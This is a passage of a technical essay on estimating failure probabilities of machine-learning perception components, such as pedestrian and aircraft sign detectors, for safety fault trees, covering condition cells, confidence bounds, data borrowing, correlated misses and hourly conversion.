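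According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), redundancy works reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera but the radar still measures range. It can fail when software delays the data before the car combines them, or when sensors drift out of alignment while each still appears healthy. Dividing operating conditions by weather and light would not reveal these shared causes of failure, so they need their own basic events.

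### A cell with 22 pedestrians

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show with real data how an overall figure can hide poor performance in a particular condition. They tested a YOLOv12 detector on driving images from BDD100K and sorted the results by weather and time of day. The detector found 65.3% of about 24,650 pedestrians overall and 65.0% of those in clear daylight. It found 58.1% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

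Even if the 22 pedestrians were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 8% to 45%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several of them may appear in the same image. The cell accounts for only 17 of the detector's 8,549 misses, so it hardly affects the overall miss rate. Separating it matters more for a car that often drives in fog, or for deciding whether a car should drive in fog at all.

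To avoid extreme conclusions from small cells, Herd and colleagues combine the data with a prior assumption:

estimated detection rate = (d + a · W) / (n + W)

Here d is the number of objects detected, n is the number present, a is the detection rate assumed before seeing any data, and W is the weight of that assumption, measured in imaginary observations. They set a to 0.5 and W to 2, which gives a detection rate of 0.25 for fog at dawn or dusk. The detector missed the only truck in their data for foggy nights, and the formula gives a rate of one third instead of zero.

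An estimate of a third is more sensible than zero, but it comes mostly from the assumed value of a. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate for trucks on foggy nights from 7% to 60%. The same change moves the estimate for pedestrians in fog only from 22% to 28%, and barely affects the one for clear daylight. Herd and colleagues report W / (n + W) as the uncertainty of each cell, which is 0.67 for trucks on foggy nights, so an engineer can see which estimates depend most on the prior.

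Small cells are also vulnerable to errors in recognising the conditions. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians from clear daylight, or 42 people, end up in the cell for fog at dawn or dusk by mistake. The detector found about 27 of them, so the estimate for the foggy cell doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. Herd and colleagues' formula would then reduce the cell's uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, even though its estimate had become less accurate. They nevertheless conclude from a similar experiment that such mistakes do not produce falsely precise results. Their method can divide an observation between cells when the conditions are uncertain, for example 80% to one and 20% to another, but this helps only if the car estimates that uncertainty accurately.

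### How quickly the data run out

A good detector may have no failures at all in most cells. If it has none in n independent demands, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Suppose developers record 30,000 encounters without a miss and divide them equally between cells. The 95% upper confidence bound for each cell is the miss probability at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no misses in that cell.

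| Cells | Encounters per cell | Bound for any one cell | Bound if all must hold together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.0064 |
| 600 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The last column is higher because 30 separate bounds, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, are unlikely to all be right. Developers can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of cells. Real cells also differ in size, so a condition that makes up 0.1% of all encounters would have only 30 encounters and a bound of almost 10%.

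Splitting the data does not make the detector's total risk less certain. If the 30,000 encounters are representative, the bound of 0.0001 still holds for the average, and adding up the 30 cell bounds would overstate the risk thirtyfold. Analysts need the cell bounds when they want to know the risk in one condition or when they combine two sensors.

For example, suppose two sensors both have no misses in the 30,000 encounters. Squaring the overall bound gives one joint miss in 100 million encounters, but this requires the sensors to be independent across all conditions. Without assuming independence, the data only limit joint misses to one in 10,000. If the sensors are independent within each of the 30 cells, analysts can multiply one sensor's highest cell bound by the other's overall bound, which gives 0.0064 × 0.0001, or about one in 1.6 million. With 600 cells, the limit rises to about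 one in 59,000. Finer cells make the independence assumption more plausible but weaken the bound.

Measuring a rate accurately takes far more data than bounding it when there are no failures. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a formula for the number of tests in each cell:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured success rate, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Keeping the error within 0.003 with 95% confidence requires about 205,000 tests per cell, whereas 1,000 failure-free tests are enough to put an upper bound of 0.003 on the failure rate. The formula requires so many tests because it holds for any success rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. It also covers only one cell, and keeping the error within the limit in 30 cells at once would require nearly twice as many tests in each.

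#### Counting combinations

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of conditions. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) defines a situation by a list of yes-or-no environmental variables. Ten variables give 1,024 situations, and twenty give more than a million. Herd and colleagues expect a realistic operational design domain to have dozens of dimensions. Many cells would then have little data, and their estimates would mostly reflect the prior.

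Many combinations of operating conditions never occur, such as snow on a hot afternoon. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the operational design domain from data, partly to capture such dependencies between conditions. This could remove many empty cells. However, a rare combination that nobody has recorded looks the same in the data as an impossible one.

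*SCOUT* (2025) accepts that exposing a system to every possible event is usually impractical and calls for lightweight tools to check which scenarios a dataset covers. Counting pairs of conditions instead of complete combinations can reduce the task. *WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for simulated driving tests, combines the share of single categories that appear in the tests with the share of pairs that appear. Twenty yes-or-no variables have only 760 pairs of values, so a developer could plausibly test them all.

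Pairs are a sensible choice because, as *WM-Cov* notes, driving failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour. But a test set can include every pair and still omit a dangerous combination of three, such as rain, darkness and an unlit street. A pair also counts as covered after a single test, which is enough to find an obvious weakness but gives almost no information about the failure rate.

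### Tens of thousands of cells

A group based mainly at the University of Liverpool has taken fine division much further. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the space of possible inputs itself instead of conditions such as rain. Their method has four steps:

1. They find the smallest distance between two examples with different correct labels, and make the cells slightly smaller than this. Every input in a cell should then have the same correct label.
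2. They estimate how often an input falls in each cell. For this they use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each recorded input and adds the bumps together.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and measure the share that the model misclassifies. The correct label comes from the examples in the cell. If there are none, it comes from a majority vote of the model's own answers. If examples in one cell have different labels, they set its failure probability to 1.
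4. They multiply each cell's failure probability by its frequency and add the results. They also combine the variances of the estimates to calculate an upper bound.

The last step again sums over conditions, this time tens of thousands of them. In the main example, the inputs are points in a unit square, and the smallest distance between points with different labels is 0.004013. Cells with sides of 0.004 divide the square into a 250 by 250 grid.

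| Dataset | Cells tested | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 62,500 | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 62,500 | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 170,000 | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 23,000 | 8.5% | 23.4% |

For all three sets of points, the estimated failure probability is lower than the error on test data, by almost a factor of ten in the sparse case. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference in the main example to the model's robustness. But if the test data represent real use, as the method assumes, the test error directly estimates the same probability. The majority vote is a more likely explanation. If the model is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority label is also wrong, so none of the model's errors there are counted.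 This would also explain why the gap is largest with sparse data, where more cells are empty, and smallest with dense data.

The upper bounds also need checking. For the main example, Zhao and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0049, but their formula gives about 0.0088 for that variance. They may have listed standard deviations as variances. If not, the published bound is too low.

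#### From points to photographs

The grid becomes impossible for images. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each would produce about 10⁹²⁵ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, and divide this smaller space. They test only the most frequently used cells, by making small changes to images from each. Testing the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 one after another, at 6.74 seconds each, would take about 43 hours. They suggest assigning untested cells either a cautious failure probability of 1 or the average for the tested cells, which assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

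In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) replace the most frequent cells with a random sample of small regions around recorded images. They weight each region's failure probability by its estimated frequency. This weighting is questionable because they also assume that the recorded images represent real use. If so, a random sample already contains common kinds of image more often than rare ones, and weighting by frequency counts this difference twice. The failure estimate would then be too low if common images are easier to classify. On MNIST, the weighted estimate is indeed much lower than the unweighted one.

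Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage, and to a real ground robot that reads five kinds of sign. They also included misclassification by the underwater vehicle in a fault tree, as an event contributing to the vehicle coming too close to the equipment it inspects. The estimates stabilised as they sampled more regions. Training on deliberately altered images lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure probability. For the ground robot, the same kind of training reduced mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that the training may have made the robot less reliable overall.

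Both papers acknowledge three unsolved problems: estimating the frequency of inputs accurately in a space with so many dimensions, labeling untested regions without people, and determining how inputs are distributed within each small region. They also acknowledge that treating the errors in different cells' estimates as independent is hard to justify.

These cells have another weakness when used in a fault tree. A small change to a photograph of a sunny street does not turn it into the same street in fog, so testing the region around the sunny image reveals little about how the model performs in fog. A driver or a rain sensor also cannot recognise a region of compressed image space. The method is more useful for checking how a model responds to small variations than for defining its degraded states.

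### Softening the boundaries

One reason to divide conditions finely is to avoid large jumps in risk at the boundary between two cells. Another way to avoid them is to blur the boundary, which Gerber and colleagues tried with the decision tree in their uncertainty wrapper. The tree gives each group of operating conditions an upper bound on the detector's error rate.

All five alternatives compared with the ordinary tree made the estimates change more gradually. A random forest averages many trees whose boundaries fall in different places. In a fuzzy tree, a pedestrian can belong partly to several branches. For example, someone 8.76 metres away might count half towards the estimate for short distances and half towards the one for medium distances. A soft tree does the same with a smooth S-shaped curve. The fourth alternative averages several fuzzy trees, and the fifth averages several soft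 trees.

| Method | Brier score (lower is better) | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.0007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.123 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Several soft trees | 0.163 | 0.163 |

Only the random forest had a better Brier score than the decision tree, and the improvement was small. Gerber and colleagues also found that all the alternatives were far less reliable and tended to be overconfident. They conclude that softening is a trade-off. An engineer can follow one path through a decision tree to see where an estimate came from, whereas an estimate from a fuzzy tree with eight levels may combine up to 256 leaves.

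The unreliability figures probably exaggerate the problem, for the same reason that tiny cells do. Unreliability compares each predicted error rate with the observed rate among all examples that received that prediction. A decision tree has few leaves, so thousands of examples share each prediction. A soft tree can give almost every example a slightly different prediction, and the observed error rate for a single example is always 0 or 1. A prediction of 10% then looks wrong even if it is accurate on average. This would explain the near-identical values in the two columns for soft trees. Grouping similar predictions before the comparison would give a fairer result. The overall Brier scores do not have this problem and still favour the decision tree over the fuzzy and soft methods.

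### Sharing data between cells

Engineers can keep fine cells and compensate for the lack of data by using results from one cell to improve the estimate for another. Medical researchers do this when a trial has many small groups of patients. *Using phase II data for the analysis of phase III studies* (2016) describes the usual tool, a hierarchical model. It represents both the data within each group and how the true rates vary between groups, and it pulls extreme results towards the average.

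The formula that Herd and colleagues use can illustrate this, with misses in place of detections. A hierarchical model estimates the prior rate and its weight from all the cells together, instead of fixing them in advance. Suppose the estimates are an average miss rate of 0.02 and a weight of 100 encounters. A cell with 50 misses in 1,000 encounters then gets an estimate of 52/1,100, or 0.047, close to its measured rate of 0.05. A cell with 2 misses in 20 gets 4/120, or 0.033, a third of its measured rate. This lower estimate is an improvement if the second cell was unlucky, but if the detector really does miss 10% of pedestrians there, the estimate is too low by two thirds.

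Borrowing can be large. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) examines a cancer trial with ten tumour types, one of which had only two patients. Under a full hierarchical model, the estimate for each type was as precise as one based on 54 to 78 patients, so nearly all the information about the smallest group came from people with other tumours. The source of that information matters too. In a study of four blades, *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (2023) found that the blade with plentiful data largely determined the average towards which the model pulled the others. For a pedestrian detector, the condition with the most data would probably be dry daylight.

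Such models often help. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), which considers trials with about 10 to 30 subgroups, cites evidence from repeated trials that borrowing information across subgroups can predict results better than separate estimates. But a lower average error across all cells is a poor guide to safety if the model makes its largest errors in the most dangerous cells.

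#### Limiting what cells can borrow

One safeguard is to let only similar cells share data. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) lets results for Python programming inform the estimate for C++, but not the one for legal questions. A developer could similarly let different kinds of night driving share data, while keeping daylight separate. The paper also uses a range of prior assumptions instead of one, and reports the resulting range of estimates. In the example above, changing the prior's weight from 20 to 200 encounters lowers the estimate for the small cell from 0.06 to 0.027.

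Data can also suggest which cells belong together, but small samples make the grouping unstable. *Overlapping Indices for Dynamic Information Borrowing in Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2023) compares methods that sort the tumour types in the same cancer trial into groups with high and low response rates. One method put four types in the high group, and another put only two of those four in it.

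Another kind of model estimates separate effects for weather, light and road type, and then combines them. With five kinds of weather, three kinds of light and four kinds of road, it needs only ten parameters to cover 60 cells. It assumes that each condition has the same proportional effect whatever the others are. Suppose rain doubles the miss rate in daylight, from 0.001 to 0.002. The model would predict that rain also doubles the night rate, from 0.01 to about 0.02. If the true rate on wet nights is 0.1 because headlights reflect off the road, the prediction is a fifth of what it should be.

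#### Merging cells

The simplest solution is to set a minimum number of encounters per cell and merge any cell that falls below it. To show a failure probability below 0.01 with 95% confidence, a cell needs about 300 failure-free encounters, so a cell with fewer, such as fog at dawn, would have to be merged into a larger one. The merged estimate is valid only while the mix of conditions in the cell stays the same.

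Merging cells with similar risks loses less information than merging cells with similar names. In the two-sensor example, combining dry daylight with dry nights changed the result by only 2%, whereas combining the two kinds of night lowered it by 59%. For an AND gate, merged conditions should carry similar risk for both sensors. A decision tree can find suitable boundaries, as it does in an uncertainty wrapper. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses one to learn the limits of operating conditions for an automated parking system and to update them from operational data.

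#### Testing where it matters

Developers can also collect more data in rare, risky conditions, since the sum over conditions corrects for how often each one occurs. For a fixed number of tests, the estimate of the total is most precise when the number in each cell is proportional to:

P(c) · √(p_c · (1 − p_c))

Here P(c) is the cell's share of encounters and p_c is the probability being measured in that cell. To measure one sensor's average miss rate in the pedestrian example, developers should run 27% of the tests on wet nights, which make up only 5% of encounters. They would need fewer than half as many tests as if they followed the natural frequencies. To measure how often both sensors miss the same person, they should run 68% of the tests on wet nights, and would need about a tenth as many.

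To get these savings, developers need a rough idea of the miss rates in advance, which they can get from a small pilot test. The weights also have to be right, since doubling the share of wet nights would nearly double the probability of a joint miss. The extra tests must also resemble ordinary driving within each cell. If developers run all their wet-night tests on a lit track, they will measure a miss rate of 5% per sensor instead of 10%, however many tests they do.

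## What counts as one demand: a frame, an object or an encounter

For each set of operating conditions, the failure probability is the number of failures divided by the number of demands. A demand can be a single camera image or a car's whole approach to a pedestrian, and the choice can change that probability by a factor of thousands. For example, a detector that misses a sign in 10% of images might overlook one sign in 20,000 or one sign in ten, depending on how its misses are spread among the signs.

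### Three units

A frame is one camera image. If a pedestrian is visible for four seconds to a camera that takes ten images a second, the detector has 40 chances to find the person. Test datasets mostly consist of labelled images, so the miss rate per frame is the easiest to measure. However, it doesn't reflect the order of the misses, so four misses scattered over the 40 frames and four in a row both give a rate of 10%.

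An object is one physical thing, such as a sign or a person, followed through every frame in which it appears. To count missed objects, engineers need a rule for combining frames, such as treating a sign as found once the detector has reported it six times. Unless the rule includes a deadline, a pedestrian counts as found even if the car first detects them from two metres away.

An encounter is the whole period in which the system must respond to one object or situation, and it fails if the system responds inadequately or too late. Five people crossing the road together are five objects but one encounter. A car that detects only four of them has missed 20% of the objects but will probably still stop for the group. Encounters are the closest of the three units to harm, but a failed encounter does not show which component was at fault. Failed encounters should also be rare, so measuring their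 rate takes much more driving.

### From missed signs to missed images

Pai works from the second unit back to the first. His system for taxiing aircraft, which warns the crew when a network detects a No Entry sign, is adapted from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. The derivation has four steps:

1. The safety assessment allows 0.0004 failures to detect a sign per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the objective is 0.0002 per sign. Pai states it per taxi operation, which amounts to one sign each time the aircraft taxis.
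2. The network gets 12 images of each sign. The system must detect signs from up to 85 metres away. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to brake. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images at ten per second.
3. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. Seven misses are therefore enough to lose the sign.
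4. If every image has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the probability of losing the sign is:

P(sign missed) = Σ_{k=7}^{12} C(12, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(12−k)

The result equals the objective of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that value, the probability of missing a sign is 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

Counting objects is nearly the same as counting encounters here, because the 12 images end at about the point where the crew must receive the warning. A sign confirmed in those images is therefore confirmed in time, although the count does not include whether the pilot then brakes.

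Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image, almost twice his 0.1, and required only five detections. They used a Poisson distribution, which Pai considers poorly justified, and acknowledged that a binomial formula like his would be more precise. With five detections required and a miss rate of 0.19, Pai's formula gives a probability of 0.0004, twice the objective. The highest miss rate that meets the objective is about 0.17. Most of the gap between 0.19 and 0.1 therefore comes from the easier confirmation rule and Pai's margin, and only a little from the choice of distribution.

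### Twelve images of the same sign

The formula assumes that the network's errors on the 12 images are independent, but the images cover little more than a second and show the same sign in the same light from almost the same angle. If the network cannot recognise a faded sign from 85 metres, it may well fail again from 80.

Suppose the network misses 1% of signs in every image that shows them, perhaps because they are faded or partly covered, and misses each of the other signs in about 9.1% of its images. The overall miss rate per image is still 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091, or 0.1. But the aircraft now misses at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the objective. In the table, every network has a miss rate of exactly 0.1 per image.

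| How the misses are distributed | Correlation between images of a sign | Share of signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0.005% |
| The miss rate varies a little between signs | 0.01 | 0.018% |
| 1% of signs are missed in every image | 0.09 | 1.0% |
| 10% of signs are missed in every image and the rest in none | 1 | 10% |

The objective is 0.02%, so Pai's margin covers a correlation of only about 0.01. The second row assumes that miss rates follow a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, so most signs have a rate between 0.05 and 0.16. Miss rates for real signs probably vary more, since some signs are clean and well lit and others are not.

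The aircraft can lose more signs than it would under full correlation. At a miss rate of 0.1 per image, a sign has 1.2 missed images on average, and seven are enough to lose it. If all the misses came in groups of exactly seven per sign, the aircraft would lose 1.2/7, or 17%, of the signs. To guarantee the objective without any assumption about correlation, developers would need a miss rate of about 0.00012 per image, more than 800 times stricter than 0.1.

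Extra images help much less than the formula suggests. If engineers doubled the camera's frame rate and required 12 detections out of 24, missed signs would be nearly 600 times rarer according to the formula. But the signs that the network never recognises would still make up 1% of the total.

### Requirements and verification

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, so his formula's independence condition is not met. As with his fault tree, he responds that the formula only sets requirements and that engineers must verify the network separately, with realistic, correlated data. He also argues that random behaviour lies between two extremes, a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. A requirement based on random behaviour is therefore the tolerable worst case, and any network that meets it will meet the objective.

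The first part of this defence is reasonable if engineers verify the original objective, included in Pai's list, of fewer than 0.0002 missed signs per taxi operation. A network that meets this objective in realistic tests is good enough, however its misses are distributed. The requirement of 0.1 per image is then a useful target during development, but meeting it does not show that the network meets the objective.

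The argument about random behaviour is wrong for the per-image requirement. All four networks in the table meet it, but two miss far more signs than the objective allows. Random misses are a favourable case because they rarely fall on the same sign seven times.

Pai's calculation of how much test data is needed has a related weakness. To keep the measured miss rate within 0.012 of the true one, with a 0.1% chance of a larger error, he requires 26,393 independent images. Developers could meet this requirement with one image of each of 26,393 signs, but they couldn't then tell whether any sign would be missed repeatedly. If they instead took 12 images of each of 2,200 signs, the images would not be independent, but developers would probably notice that about 22 signs were missed in all 12 images.

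Verifying the objective directly takes more signs. To show with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below 0.0002 per sign, developers need about 15,000 independent signs without a miss, or about 7,500 average flights.

Pai also sets a limit for each sign, a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187, or about two missed images out of 12. Enforcing this limit for every sign would rule out signs that the network never detects. But a network that missed images independently at the permitted rate of 0.1 would break the limit for 11% of signs, even though the system confirms any sign with up to six misses. The limit would be more useful as a warning that a particular sign needs investigation.

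### How long the gaps last

A car usually has to track an object for longer than 1.2 seconds, so the length of each gap in detection also matters. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with Baidu's Apollo software (*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). They replaced Apollo's perception system with a model that received the true positions of all objects and then removed or altered some of them.

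In one set of tests, the car approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light. The model switched between detecting the vehicle and missing it, staying in each state for up to ten seconds on average. Piazzoni and colleagues ran each experiment at least 30 times. The share of runs without a collision rose as the car detected the vehicle more often, but stopped rising once it did so about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Even when the car detected the vehicle in few frames, it could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

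The result was different for a pedestrian crossing the road. The model reported the person in every frame, so the miss rate was zero, but it sometimes treated the person as a new object from one frame to the next. As the probability of this approached 0.5, the car could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, failed to predict that their paths would cross, and did not brake. Frequent short interruptions were dangerous here, although the car had coped with them when following a vehicle that was always in its path.

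In a third test, the car failed to deal safely with a pedestrian standing in the road even when perception was perfect. The software that plans the car's movements was at fault, so counting failed encounters would have made the detector look worse than it was. The perception errors in these tests were all artificial, and the experiments do not show how long a real detector's gaps last.

The crossing test imitated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) explain that several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the system never settled on a single object class and so could not predict her path. They present a formal language for requirements that cover several frames. For example, the system must classify a new object within one second and keep that class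 until the object disappears. A looser version requires the right class in at least four out of five frames. Software can check some of these requirements in recorded data without correct labels, since if an object's class changes from cyclist to pedestrian, the system must have been wrong at least once.

#### Nine misses and then five more

Salvi and colleagues use the tracker from the earlier stopped-car example. It drops an object after nine consecutive misses, so the hazardous misperception pattern is again a 14-frame gap.

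How often such a gap occurs depends heavily on whether one miss makes another more likely. Suppose a detector misses a visible car in 10% of frames, at ten frames per second. If the misses are independent, a gap of 14 frames or more occurs about once in three billion hours of watching a car. If the miss rate is still 10% but each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the average gap is only half a second, but gaps of 14 frames or more occur about 40 times an hour.

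Engineers should also state the length of a gap in seconds. Nine frames last 0.9 seconds at 10 frames per second but 0.45 seconds at 20, so the same tracker would drop objects sooner at a higher frame rate.

#### Sequences of five images

One requirement for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system from Borg and colleagues, is that at most 1% of half-second, five-frame sequences contain more than one missed frame.

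Unlike an average miss rate, the requirement on sequences limits bursts of misses, but it doesn't specify how the bad 1% of sequences are distributed among pedestrians. The detector has to work once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, which is enough time for eight half-second sequences. If the bad sequences are concentrated, the detector could miss 1% of pedestrians for the entire four seconds. If they are spread out, 8% of pedestrians could each have one bad sequence, and the car would probably still brake for all of them. A limit on the share of pedestrians whom the detector misses throughout the approach would distinguish the two cases.

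If one detection is enough to trigger braking, combining frames makes false alarms more likely. SMIRK's limit for false positives is 0.1% per image. At that rate, the chance of at least one false positive over the 40 images in a four-second approach to a harmless object is about 4% if the errors are independent. SMIRK has a separate check for unfamiliar images that should reject some of these false positives. Requiring several detections before braking would also reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more pedestrians.

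### Estimating the correlation

Developers can estimate correlation from ordinary test recordings if they label each object with an identity as well as a position. For objects with the same number of images, the simplest method is to count the missed images for each object and see how much the counts vary:

variance = m · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

Here m is the number of images of each object, p is the miss rate per image, and ρ is the average correlation between two images of the same object. With 12 images and a miss rate of 0.1, independent misses give a variance of 1.08 in the number of misses per object. If the network misses 1% of signs in all 12 of their images and the overall miss rate is still 0.1, the variance doubles to 2.16, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.09.

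Dividing the number of images by the term in square brackets gives the equivalent number of independent images for estimating the miss rate. In this example the term is 2, so 26,400 images provide only as much information as 13,200 independent ones.

The aircraft can lose different shares of signs even when the average miss rate and the correlation are the same. Suppose the network misses 55% of signs at a rate of 0.18 per image and never misses the rest. The average rate is again 0.1 and the correlation is again 0.09, but the aircraft loses only 0.12% of signs instead of 1%. Developers therefore also need to look at the signs with the most misses, and count the lost signs directly if they have enough data.

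To model the length of gaps, developers can fit a two-state model like the one Piazzoni and colleagues used. They calculate the fraction of detections followed by a miss (a) and the fraction of misses followed by a detection (b). The miss rate is then a/(a + b), the average gap is 1/b frames, and the correlation between neighbouring frames is 1 − a − b. In the example with long gaps, b is 0.2 and a is about 0.022, so the correlation is 0.78.

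Under this model, the chance of recovering from a miss is the same after one missed frame as after 20. That assumption suits a pedestrian who passes behind a lamp post better than one the detector cannot recognise at all. Developers can check it by comparing the longest gaps in detection in the recordings with those the model predicts. They should also report separately any objects that the detector never found, since the ends of the recording cut those gaps short.

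### Converting to an hourly rate

Regulators often set targets per hour, while tests produce failures per demand. The conversion is simple:

failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure per demand

Both factors must use the same unit. Pai's average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs, so his objective of 0.0002 per sign corresponds to 0.0001 missed signs per flight hour. That is a tenth of the 0.001 per flight hour allowed for the whole failure condition, which the safety assessment classes as minor. If the network misses 1% of signs, the rate is 0.005 per flight hour, five times that limit.

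If each image counts as a demand, an average flight has 24 demands, one for each image of a sign. At a miss rate of 0.1, the network misses 2.4 images per flight, or 0.6 per flight hour. If those misses are independent, the aircraft misses only 0.000025 signs per flight hour, about 24,000 times fewer. An analyst who entered 0.6 in a fault tree as the hourly rate of missed signs would reject a network that met its objective.

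The 18 crashes an hour implied by the assurance case from Salvi and colleagues come from multiplying their miss rate per frame by 80 encounters an hour, which treats each encounter as a single frame. That figure is right if the detector either detects a stopped car throughout the approach or never detects it. If misses are independent and each approach lasts 55 frames, a run of 14 misses occurs only about three times in a million hours. The actual rate depends on how long the misses last, which Salvi and colleagues did not measure.

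An hourly rate also depends on the route. A pilot at a complicated airport might pass eight signs on a flight instead of two, which would quadruple the hourly rate even though the network and the signs were no worse. A rate per sign is easier to transfer from one airport to another if the signs are similar.

Analysts usually calculate the probability of at least one failure over a longer period as 1 − e^(−λT), where λ is the hourly failure rate and T is the number of hours. At 0.000025 misses per flight hour, the chance of missing at least one sign in 10,000 flight hours is about 22%. This assumes that encounters are independent, as the earlier formula assumed for images. That assumption can fail, because an aircraft based at an airport with one sign the network can't recognise might miss that sign every day, while another aircraft with the same network never misses any.

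### Choosing the unit

Counting each frame as a demand is suitable for comparing two versions of a network on the same images, and for finding the kinds of image that need more training data. But a developer might still prefer the version with a slightly higher miss rate if its gaps in detection are shorter. Engineers who design a tracker or a confirmation rule need to know the length of each gap and the number of detections before the deadline.

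A basic event in a fault tree should normally be a failed encounter for a single component. For the sign detector, this means failing to confirm the sign before the crew needs the warning. For a car with a camera and a radar, it means one sensor failing to report a pedestrian in time for the car to stop. Failure must be defined the same way for both sensors, because an AND gate combines failures in the same encounter. If the camera's figure is per frame and the radar's is per pedestrian, their product has no clear meaning.

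A car deciding whether to slow down cannot wait for the encounter to end, so it has to use the current gap in detections. For example, it can treat the detector as degraded once it has failed to detect a tracked object for 0.3 seconds. Developers can then use complete encounters to check whether a 0.3-second threshold leaves the car enough time to stop. This rule cannot flag a pedestrian the detector has never found, because the tracker has no record of that pedestrian.

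## Whether failure rates for such states are stable

A failure probability in a fault tree is a prediction based on past results. Suppose a detector missed 10% of the pedestrians it encountered on wet nights last winter. That rate will hold next winter only if the wet nights are similar and the car still has the same network.

### Three kinds of change

The average miss rate can change in three ways. Each condition's share of encounters can change, for example if it rains more often. The miss rate within a condition can change, perhaps because more wet-night driving happens on unlit streets. Developers can replace the network, which may change every miss rate at once. The table applies each change to the fictitious pedestrian example.

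| Change | Dry daylight | Dry night | Wet night | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% × 0.001 | 15% × 0.01 | 5% × 0.1 | 0.0073 |
| More wet nights | 75% × 0.001 | 15% × 0.01 | 10% × 0.1 | 0.0123 |
| More misses on wet nights | 80% × 0.001 | 15% × 0.01 | 5% × 0.2 | 0.0123 |
| New network | 80% × 0.0005 | 15% × 0.005 | 5% × 0.12 | 0.0072 |

If wet nights rise from 5% to 10% of encounters and dry daylight falls by five percentage points, the average miss rate rises by 68%, even though the detector performs as before in every condition. The average rises by almost the same amount if wet nights stay at 5% but their miss rate doubles. An analyst who tracks only the average can't tell which has happened, although only the second change is a reason for new test data and perhaps a lower speed limit in the rain.

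The new network halves the miss rate in dry conditions and slightly lowers the average miss rate. But it misses 20% more people on wet nights, when the radar in the earlier example is also at its worst. The camera and radar would then both miss the pedestrian in 312 of every million encounters, up from 273.

When shares and miss rates both change, an analyst can separate their effects:

new average − old average = Σ_c [P′(c) − P(c)] · p_c + Σ_c P′(c) · [p′_c − p_c]

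Here p_c is the miss rate in condition c, and the primes mark the later period. If wet nights become twice as common and their miss rate also doubles, the average rises by 0.015. The change in shares accounts for 0.005 of this and the change in miss rates for 0.010. Using the new miss rates in the first sum and the old shares in the second would swap these figures, so analysts should say which version they use.

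### The case for a constant rate

Pai argues that a fixed network has a constant failure probability as long as its input images keep coming from the same distribution. Because the network is deterministic, its long-run share of errors can change only if the mix of images changes. The argument doesn't require successive images to be independent. It also doesn't determine the failure probability, which Pai describes as unknown.

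The reasoning comes from conventional software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program's faults are present from the beginning, and that its errors look random only because its surroundings supply inputs randomly. If each input has the same failure probability p and the program receives K inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is:

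1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

This is the formula for hardware with a constant failure rate, so an analyst can use it in the same fault tree.

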